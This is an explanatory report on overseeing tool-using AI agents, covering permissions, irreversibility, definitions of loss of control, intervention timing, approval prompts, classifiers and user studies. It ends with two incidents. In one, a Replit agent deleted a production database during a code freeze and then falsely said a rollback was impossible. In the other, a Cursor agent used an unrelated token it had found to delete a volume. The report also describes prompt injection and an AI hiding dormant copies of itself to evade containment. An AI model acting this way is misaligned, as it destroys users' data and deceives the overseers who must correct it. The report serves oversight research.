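# Oversight of AI systems that use tools and operate machines, and how to recognise a point of no return

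## How AI systems act on the world, and what makes an action irreversible

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. Agents now write and run software, edit databases, send messages and place orders, and some AI systems steer vehicles or adjust industrial machinery. Oversight of these systems consists of rules and technical limits on what they may access, checks on what they do, and people and devices that can stop them. Much of this is ordinary administration. The larger worry is that people might one day lose the ability to direct or shut down a capable AI system. The point of no return is the state after which nothing people do can regain control without unacceptable losses.

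A chatbot's bad advice does damage only if a person acts on it, but an agent can act on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, warns that an agent's failure could cause harm directly, with no opportunity for anyone to intervene.

### From text to action

Most current agents are built around a language model, which can only produce output such as text. To let the model act, a developer connects it to ordinary software and gives it a list of tools, which are functions the agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a mailbox or a database. The developer describes what each tool does and what inputs it takes. When the model produces a request in the agreed format, the software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then produces another request or a final answer. *How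 tool use works*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes this as a contract between application and model, in which the model "never runs anything on its own".

Suppose someone asks an agent to cancel a hotel booking. The model produces a request that names the cancellation tool and the booking number. The software checks whether this agent is allowed to cancel bookings for this customer. If it isn't, the room stays booked. Otherwise, the software sends the command to the hotel's system, which releases the room and returns a confirmation.

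The check is valuable because it sits outside the model. Attackers can hijack the model's output by hiding instructions in a web page or database that the agent reads, a technique known as prompt injection. A rule in ordinary code stays the same even if the model reads a malicious page. However, the rule blocks only what it is written to block, so if it allows every cancellation, a hijacked agent can cancel every booking.

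Oversight also depends on whose computer runs the tool. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the customer's own application, from server tools such as web search, which Anthropic runs. The customer can check a client tool request before running it, but a web search on Anthropic's servers has already happened by the time the customer sees the answer, so the customer decides beforehand whether to offer that tool.

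When an AI system operates a machine, the software sends a command to a controller, which drives an actuator. An actuator is a device that turns a signal into physical movement or change, such as a valve, a motor or a brake. The model still makes a request, and a request to open a valve by 60 per cent can look identical whether the valve is real or simulated.

### What an agent can reach, and what it may do

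Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish affordances from permissions in a playbook for policymakers. An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the environment that an AI system could use to affect the world. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance, which the operator can narrow, limit in time or withdraw. For example, if an AI system is connected to a mailbox and allowed to read mail but not send it, the mailbox is the affordance and the read-only access is the permission.

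Both differ from capability, which is what the model could do if it had the chance. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that AI companies can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, also makes this distinction. It counts skill at using tools and controlling physical systems among a model's capabilities, and access to tools, computing power or critical infrastructure among its affordances. Researchers still understand poorly how a model's capabilities and tendencies might lead to a loss of control, so Stix and colleagues concentrate on the setting around the model. An operator can change that setting quickly by listing an agent's connections and removing some of them.

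The usual guide for setting permissions is least privilege, the rule that a system gets only the permissions its task needs. Stix and colleagues recommend that the operator first ask whether the task needs the affordance, then go through every action it would make possible and restrict permissions accordingly. For example, an agent that summarises invoices needs to read one folder but doesn't need a payment tool. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. Someone therefore needs to keep guarding the list of permissions after the initial setup.

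Permissions also determine how a person oversees an agent's actions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, actions proceed without approval, but a person watches and can interrupt them. The same agent can work under both arrangements. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to reconstruct how a typical AI developer might run coding agents on its own systems. In this reconstruction, a person usually approves any command that is not on a pre-approved list, automated monitors flag suspicious activity, and human auditors look closely at only a minority of cases.

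### When an action cannot be undone

An action is irreversible when people cannot reasonably undo its effects with the means available. The same command may be reversible or irreversible, depending on the circumstances. If an agent deletes a file, a technician can restore it in minutes from a backup that the agent could not reach. Without such a backup, the deletion may be final. Once an email has reached the recipient, the sender can apologise or send a correction, but cannot make the recipient forget it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a similar case, a privacy breach in which an agent passed a user's private image to a third-party tool. Deleting the image afterwards would not show who had already seen or copied it.

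Whether an action is reversible depends as much on the cost and time needed to undo it as on whether undoing it is technically possible. A company might in principle rebuild a lost database from paper records, but if the work took two years and the company went bankrupt in the first, few people would call the loss reversible. A cancelled hotel room is recoverable until another guest books it. The European Commission's chapter also treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Its category of risks that are difficult or impossible to reverse includes both permanent changes and lasting ones that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair.

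An operator can make some actions reversible, for example by keeping backups or by holding outgoing payments for an hour, but these measures must be in place before the system acts.

An irreversible action differs from an irreversible loss of control. If an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong customer, no one can undo the disclosure, but the operator can still switch the agent off and revoke its access to the mailbox. An operator can also lose control temporarily without lasting damage. For example, an agent in a test environment might ignore a stop command for twenty minutes, until an engineer cuts the power.

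Irreversible actions are especially dangerous when they destroy the means of control. An agent might delete the accounts administrators use to log in, or copy itself to machines that nobody is watching. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers an AI system that leaves dormant copies of itself on scattered devices and starts up again once people become less vigilant. The paper therefore separates containment, which halts the incident, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. Restoring the network before neutralisation would allow the incident to resume.

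### Two definitions of loss of control

Broadly, loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. The leading definitions differ on whether people must also be unable to recover control.

The European Commission's chapter refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and sets no condition about whether they can regain it. On a plain reading, this would include the twenty minutes with the disobedient test agent. It would also include having a stop button that works nine times in ten, because the ability has to be reliable.

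The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a much stricter definition of loss of control. It requires that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The test agent would fall far short of this definition. A stolen model that follows a criminal's orders would too, because the criminal controls it.

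That wording is new. Stix and colleagues report that the 2025 edition described loss of control as the absence of a clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses the older phrase, referring to systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The same situation can count as a loss of control under one wording but not the other. For example, an AI system might spread through every data centre in a region, where engineers could certainly stop it by cutting the region's electricity for a month. They would have a clear path to regaining control, but taking it would cause severe harm. The new wording covers this case, and the old one arguably does not. "No clear path" also depends on what people know at the time, so under the old wording a loss of control could end when someone thinks of a plan, even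 if nobody has carried it out.

Building on the new wording, Gruetzemacher argues that governments need response plans for cases where recovery is extremely costly. In his most severe class, these plans include shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects. Where recovery is impossible, a response plan is useless, and only work done beforehand is worthwhile. He suggests, for example, fitting energy facilities with physical rapid-shutdown controls that only humans can operate. Such measures could make an otherwise impossible recovery possible, though extremely costly.

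The two definitions differ partly because they serve different purposes. The EU code lists risks that a company must assess in its own models, so a broad definition makes sense. The international review examines especially severe scenarios and expressly separates them from today's cases of AI systems behaving in unwanted ways. Unlike the Singapore text, it also leaves out passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions and come to depend on AI, perhaps losing the skill to take over. The EU wording is more useful for a rule that a company must apply day to day, because an engineer can test whether a stop command works, whereas "extremely costly" has no figure attached. Stix and colleagues try to reconcile the definitions with a scale of severity and persistence.

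What counts as evidence of loss of control depends on the definition. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates such scenarios as only weakly plausible but still recommends continued monitoring. Neither finding rules out lesser failures, such as an agent that sometimes ignores the stop button, which can meet the EU definition while falling far short of the severe one.

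### Stopping in time

Neither definition mentions a clock. Carlucci and colleagues add one: in their account, people have lost control when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes within the time needed to prevent serious harm. A simple condition captures the idea:

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time to irreversible harm

Detection runs from the start of the fault until a person or device notices it. Decision runs from then until someone gives the order to stop, and stopping runs from the order until the process has halted. The right-hand side starts at the same moment as detection. The three terms on the left match the parts of the control loop that *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes as sensing, decision-making and intervention. Each part can fail through delay alone, when a sensor lags,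 a manager hesitates or the right action comes too late.

Suppose a chemical tank has room for another 1,200 litres, its outlet has jammed, and a pump adds 100 litres a minute. In 12 minutes the tank will overflow into a river, and nobody can take the chemical back out. The alarm takes 2 minutes, the operator 5 and the valve 1, so the flow stops after 8 minutes, with 4 to spare. If an AI controller set to raise output has doubled the flow, the tank overflows after 6 minutes. The operator works just as fast, but the flow stops 2 minutes too late and 400 litres reach the river.

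| Minutes | Original flow | Doubled flow | Doubled flow, automatic shut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Operator's decision | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Valve closes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Tank overflows | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The alarm, the operator and the valve all worked as designed, but the controller left them too little time. Inspecting each part on its own would have missed the problem. Eight minutes are enough only while the flow stays below 150 litres a minute (1,200 divided by 8), so the controller could be allowed up to 140. If that limit were set in hardware that the controller cannot change, the operator would still act in time, with about half a minute to spare.

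The other remedy, in the last column, is to let the alarm close the valve without waiting for the operator. That puts the tank into a safe state, meaning it can be left alone without causing harm. False alarms will then sometimes halt production unnecessarily. Gruetzemacher recommends such circuit-breakers for accidental losses of control and compares them with trading halts on stock exchanges and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors. He notes that some incidents could unfold faster than people can decide.

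Software leaves an operator less time to intervene than a tank does. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public record doesn't show whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough for the speed at which agents act. If an agent can do lasting damage in ten minutes, a 30-minute delay means the damage is done before anyone detects it, however fast the operator responds. It is even harder to judge whether oversight is fast enough to prevent a point of no return, because a tank has a known volume, but nobody has a comparable figure for the time left before control becomes unrecoverable.

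A human on the loop has to intervene before the harm occurs, every time. With a human in the loop, an action that needs approval cannot cause harm until the person says yes. The person can take five minutes or five days to decide, but must understand the request before approving it.

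## Approval prompts in a coding agent

Coding agents provide the most evidence on whether people understand what they approve, because these agents ask for approval so often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually works on a programmer's computer. It reads and edits files, runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and connects to the internet. It often has the programmer's access rights, so one wrong command can delete a day's work, publish private code or break a service customers use.

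Claude Code used to ask a person to approve most of these actions. In August 2026 Anthropic began having a second AI model make that decision by default, and published data on how people had handled the prompts. By November the new default covered interactive sessions on every subscription plan.

### Who decides in each mode

Claude Code enforces its permission rules outside the model, so instructions in a prompt influence what the model tries to do but not what the software allows, according to Anthropic's documentation. If a programmer types "never delete anything", the agent may still request a deletion, and the software may still run it. A deny rule for the delete command would block the deletion.

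The software checks each request in a fixed order, which Anthropic documents for developers. Deny rules first block any matching request. The permission mode then settles some of the remaining requests. Next, allow rules let through whatever the user has approved in advance, and the software prompts the user about the rest.

When a programmer asks Claude Code to repair a failing test in Manual mode, the agent can read the code without asking, but a prompt appears before it edits a file and another before it runs the test. If the programmer clicks "don't ask again" for the test command, the prompt for that command stops appearing. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several alternatives to Manual mode, and the main ones differ as follows.

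| Mode | What runs without a prompt | Who decides on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Mainly reading | The user, one action at a time |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands in the working folder | The user, one action at a time |
| Plan | Reading and exploring | The user, who approves a written plan before editing starts |
| Auto | Whatever the classifier allows | The classifier, and the user after repeated blocks |
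| Bypass | Nearly everything | Nobody, apart from deny rules and a few built-in exceptions |

Allow rules can make Manual mode almost the same as bypass mode. A rule for one test command removes only one kind of prompt, but a rule for any Python program removes nearly all protection, because a Python program can delete files or send data just as a shell command can. The user may not notice, because the status bar still shows Manual mode and prompts still appear for other things.

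### The classifier that replaced the prompt

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering report from March 2026, describes how auto mode sends risky requests to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks them. The classifier doesn't check tools that can only read or search. It also doesn't check edits to files inside the project, because programmers keep earlier versions of their code and can review the changes later. It checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Auto mode also suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

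The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's requests. Anthropic removes the results that tools return. It also removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision. The classifier then compares the request with more than twenty rules, which cover actions such as irreversible deletion, sending internal data elsewhere, switching off logs and skipping review on shared systems. If a rule matches and no standard exception applies, the classifier checks whether the user authorised this particular action.

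The difficult part is judging what the user has consented to. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would block that command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. In another case, someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent requested a role with full administrative control. The classifier applied the principle of least privilege to this single action and blocked the request because the role went far beyond the task.

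The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If this first pass flags a request, the classifier reasons at length before making a final decision. On 10,000 real requests from Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. The second stage cut that to 0.4 per cent, but it also let through a larger number of dangerous requests.

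When an action is blocked, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and usually tries another route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and returns to manual approval, or shuts the session down if it is running without a user interface. False alarms alone would rarely trigger the 20-block limit, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, 20 wrongful blocks would take about 5,000 harmless requests on average.

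The fallback catches an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions. It doesn't catch a dangerous action that the classifier wrongly allows, because only blocks count towards the total. An agent could therefore do irreversible damage with the counter at zero. When the fallback triggers, the decision returns to a person who may not have looked at the work for hours.

### GitLab's fixed categories

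GitLab, a platform where teams store code and run software projects, uses a simpler scheme. *Agent tool governance*, the documentation for a test version of the scheme, describes how it sorts tools into those that read, write or delete. An administrator can set each tool to always allow, always ask or always deny. By default, reading tools run freely, while writing and deleting tools prompt the user. Denied tools do not appear in the agent's list of tools.

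GitLab classifies each tool once, whereas Claude Code's classifier assesses each request in context. GitLab therefore treats a tool that deletes files the same way whether the file is a scratch note or the only copy of a contract. The fixed categories are crude, but an administrator can predict their effect. They are also a poor guide to reversibility, because overwriting a file counts as writing even though it may destroy the old contents as completely as deletion would. This matters little under the default settings, where both categories lead to a prompt, but it would matter if an administrator allowed all writing and denied all deletion.

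Some of GitLab's other rules are stricter. A project can tighten the rules of the group it belongs to but cannot loosen them. If the system that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools. However, the documentation is inconsistent about tools that have no rule. In one place the default settings apply to them, and later they are always allowed. Depending on which is correct, a deletion tool would either prompt for approval or run without any check, so an administrator would be wise to set every rule explicitly.

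The rules also have to apply wherever the agent runs. In a later version of the documentation, GitLab warns that they have no effect on agents working in its automated build-and-test system. *Governance tool rules (Ai::ToolRule) are not applied to Duo Agent Platform*, an entry in GitLab's issue tracker, reports a similar gap for sessions on a programmer's own computer. In its example, users still got a prompt for a command that an administrator had allowed, which is harmless. A deny rule with no effect would be much worse, because the administrator would believe that the agent could not use the tool.

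### How people used the prompts

Users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The March report had put the figure at 93 per cent. Anthropic attributes the high rate to approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop reading them. The rate alone doesn't prove this, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of prompts if 97 per cent were harmless.

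Users objected to plans much more often, rejecting 39 per cent of the written plans the agent presented before starting work. This suggests that people engage when a request is rare and describes the whole job. But a programmer may reject a safe plan because another design would be neater, so the difference between the two percentages is weaker evidence about safety than it appears.

People's settings give clearer evidence that they were avoiding the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. About 62 per cent had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, so they had no human in the loop from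 the start.

Anthropic could also use these settings to see approval weakening without waiting for an accident. The share of users with their own shell rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. However, Anthropic could not tell from these figures how many dangerous commands were getting through.

### A test with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Approving the prompt did no harm, since only the text had changed.

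The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The classifier alone blocked 800, and the testers alone blocked 6. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
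| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If both a person and the classifier had been required to approve every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, which is little more than half a percentage point above the classifier alone. People blocked about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it missed, or six commands. Six is a small number, but the result does not support the hope that a person and a classifier will catch each other's mistakes.

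Fatigue explains only part of this. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Even early on, they approved roughly five in six, which shorter sessions or regular breaks would not fix. Many may never have read the prompts closely, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage.

That assumption would have been reasonable, and it is the study's main weakness as a guide to ordinary work. The testers were not risking their own projects. Programmers whose own files are at risk may read prompts more carefully, although the 97 per cent approval rate in real use gives little reason to expect them to be much more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25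 per cent more code changes.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. An AI model rated the harm in each on a scale from 0 (an easily reversed change to local files) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). At level 7, which includes deleting rows from a live database, 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode.

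Anthropic examined only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, so these percentages are not shares of all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The result fits the experiment but adds less support than a comparison with randomly assigned modes would.

### What the classifier misses

The classifier's 11 per cent miss rate on clearly dangerous commands probably understates how often it misses real over-reaching, which is often less obvious. The March report includes a harder test with 52 actions from real sessions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17 per cent of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic has since changed the model behind the classifier, so the current rate may be different.

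Anthropic found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger in the actions it wrongly let through. It had taken something in the conversation as permission without checking whether that permission covered the action's full consequences. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to a force-push, a command that overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

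The best argument for asking users to approve commands is that they would often know what they had meant by "clean up". The experiment left this largely untested, because a clearly dangerous command is wrong whatever the user meant. The classifier is also an AI, by default from the same company as the agent, so the two may misread an instruction in the same way. A mistake built into the classifier can recur in every session where a similar request comes up, whereas a tired programmer's lapse affects one project.

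Whether auto mode makes a user safer therefore depends on what it replaces. It is much safer for someone who would otherwise use bypass mode. Anthropic concedes that it may be less safe for someone who reads every prompt, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is sound only if people actually read the requests, which is more likely with five a week than with a hundred a day.

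### Rules written in advance

People can instead decide what to allow before the agent starts, when nothing is interrupting them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and banking. The user's stated goals required 11 of the day's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond those goals, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

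One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and sent the rest to the person. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

People who wrote rules blocked 40 per cent of the over-reaching actions, compared with 60 per cent for those asked to approve every action and 54 per cent for those with the AI reviewer. After adjustment, the gap between writing rules and being asked to approve every action was 20.1 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between writing rules and having the AI reviewer was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

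Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they left most decisions until the agent was about to act. They then approved two-thirds of the over-reaching requests they saw. Of the 148 over-reaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Private information is the clearest example of a decision that a rule could have settled. No required action needed it, but 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" instead of "never". They couldn't have known this in advance, and keeping the choice open may have seemed prudent.

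It's unclear why the rule-writers approved more. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation because they saw fewer prompts. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already made the important decisions, but Yan didn't test this, and they saw only the prompts that their own rules had sent back. People in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so asking users about this would not have revealed the weaker protection.

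In the second group, the AI model sent all seven over-reaching actions to the person, but people approved them 46 per cent of the time. This matters for Claude Code's fallback because a classifier can refer the right actions to a person and still fail to stop them if the person approves.

Some of those approvals may have been sensible. The assistant offered to phone the airport to confirm a flight, and 88 per cent of the participants who were asked to approve each action accepted. The call went beyond the task, but many people would welcome it. Buying a lounge pass or posting travel plans in public is harder to defend, and far fewer participants agreed to either. The study also used imaginary money and data, and took only about 11 minutes. Yan later added participants to the rule-writing group alone, but the gap between the groups was similar among those recruited before that.

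Yan suggests that software could learn narrower rules from repeated decisions. For instance, it could offer to allow messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones. For reversible actions, a short countdown could give the user time to cancel. Both changes would reserve the "ask" setting for the cases that need it.

### Better approval screens

People may approve dangerous actions because the prompt leaves out what they need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. Sending it would break the user's instruction, but only someone who remembers how the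 agent made the file could tell.

Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in all. The first screen gave a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but put the action's consequence in one statement above the buttons, with links to the steps that supported it.

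| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but the study was too small to rule out no effect. After adjustment, the estimated further gain was 7.9 points, with an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The consequence statement also did not visibly help with violations that ran through several intermediate steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fuller screens.

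Participants made better decisions with the fuller screen, but they took about twice as long as with the short description and rated the work as more demanding. A programmer who gets 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27. Few programmers are likely to keep that up for long, so a fuller screen is practical only if something else first reduces the number of prompts.

Hossain and colleagues also tried the monitor behind the fourth screen as an automatic gate. It traces which data went into each file and blocks any request that would break the user's instruction or that it cannot trace. In tests with two agents, the gate cut the number of runs with a harmful result from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the monitor depends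 on a complete record of what happened to the data, and it detected far fewer violations when the researchers removed part of that record.

More explanation can also make people surer of a wrong answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that works through a web browser. The participants mostly reviewed finished work instead of approving actions beforehand. In the first study, 10 of the 12 attempts to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent guessed a child's ticket price it couldn't find, and only half of those users noticed.

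The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People spotted 39 per cent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the steps, and 65 per cent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect their difficulty. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and an agent can carry out a step badly even when the series of steps is sensible.

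In the third study, the new display combined the list with links to the supporting evidence. People who correctly spotted an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 on the ordinary display. Accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent, or two more correct judgements out of 48. However, when people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident on average with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The exact figures mean little because there were only 12 participants, but an organisation that judged the new display by speed and user confidence would have considered it a success.

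Programmers show the same overconfidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with an agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden error that passed the visible checks. They fixed 28 of 71 such errors. For 34 of the 43 errors they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Those who found the error had spent nearly twice as long on the task, so time spent was a better sign of real review than confidence.

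Visible failures seemed to make programmers more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed openly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The groups were small, but the pattern suggests that even a short run of good results can reduce attention. Participants in the studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues saw unsafe requests often, which reminded them to be careful. Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command in a whole session, which is closer to normal work, and they did much worse.

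An organisation that relies on human approval could test its staff with Anthropic's method, occasionally replacing a real prompt with a request for a dangerous action that would not run if approved. The share of these requests that reviewers block would reveal a decline in alertness that a 97 per cent approval rate hides. The planted prompts might also keep reviewers more alert, although Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that the organisation would have to repeat them often.

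## Agents that deleted production databases

A production database is the live copy that a business and its customers rely on, as opposed to copies for development or testing. Coding agents deleted the production database of one small company in July 2025 and of another in April 2026. Nobody had approved either deletion. Both companies eventually recovered their data, although their founders at first had reason to think it was permanently lost.

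### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app on Replit, a service where people build and host apps by describing them to an agent. According to a Fast Company report quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had asked the agent to build a front end for a database of business contacts. Lemkin then declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing.

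The agent needed no special credential to reach live data because Replit apps at the time used a single database for both development and live use. The access it needed to build the app therefore also let it delete the records. SaaStr says the agent ignored eleven warnings written in capital letters. Its standing instructions, kept in a file, also prohibited changes without explicit permission.

*How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026) reports that at 4:26 a.m. the agent got empty query results and ran `npm run db:push`. A command with this name usually changes a database's structure to match the program's code, but here it removed every table. A filter that looked for the word "delete" would not have stopped it. SaaStr lost 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, and its account leaves out how long the deletion took.

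The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Stack noted that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback that returned an app to an earlier checkpoint and also reversed database changes. According to the software engineer Jack Vanlightly, Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. The technology news site heise adds in *Artificial intelligence* that the app was a demo containing real data, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

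Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that NDTV reproduced, and called it unacceptable. He said Replit had backups and a one-click restore. The command and the agent's statements come from Lemkin's screenshots, and the count of eleven warnings comes from SaaStr.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company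 Railway.

To do this, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could do anything else. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token and the command `volumeDelete`. The request deleted the production database and its recent backups within nine seconds, by Crane's count.

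The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to pick up cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Published accounts disagree about the date of the deletion. Crane posted on Saturday 25 April 2026 that it had happened the previous afternoon, one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives Friday 24 April. The OECD entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is dated 27 April, after the news had spread. Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), calls Sunday the day after the incident, which puts the deletion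 a day too late.

That Sunday, Railway restored the data from "disaster backups", offsite copies it keeps whether or not a customer has set up backups. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that this took 30 minutes after he made contact with Crane, and Crane gave the same figure. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained. That probably describes the situation before Sunday, because Railway says the customer has all its data again and Crane confirmed the recovery.

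Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's fullest reply in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It supports most of Crane's account but differs on two points.

| Crane's claim | Railway's account |
|---|---|
| The agent found a token and deleted the volume with one request | Confirmed |
| The request took effect at once, with no undo | Confirmed; deletions through the website already had a 48-hour undo period |
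| Every Railway token has full powers | Disputed; narrower tokens existed, but the website didn't make the choice obvious |
| The deletion destroyed the recent backups | Partly disputed; they appeared unavailable, and offsite copies survived |
| The agent broke its written safety rules | Not addressed |

Crane's account of the agent's reasons relies on an explanation that the agent wrote afterwards, listing the rules it had broken. Landymore warns in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* that this makes the account less reliable. A language model asked to explain a mistake can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, and Replit's agent had sounded just as certain that its user's data was unrecoverable. Logs of the session would be better evidence. According to The Deep Dive, neither Anthropic nor Cursor had made a public statement.

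Railway had seen the danger eleven days earlier, on 13 April, when a customer trying to fix a conflict between two volumes used the same command and deleted the wrong one, which held production data. The customer described this in *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum. In a second thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made through the website. If Railway had then extended that period to deletions made with the command, Crane could have undone the later deletion himself.

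### Why a written instruction is weaker than a missing permission

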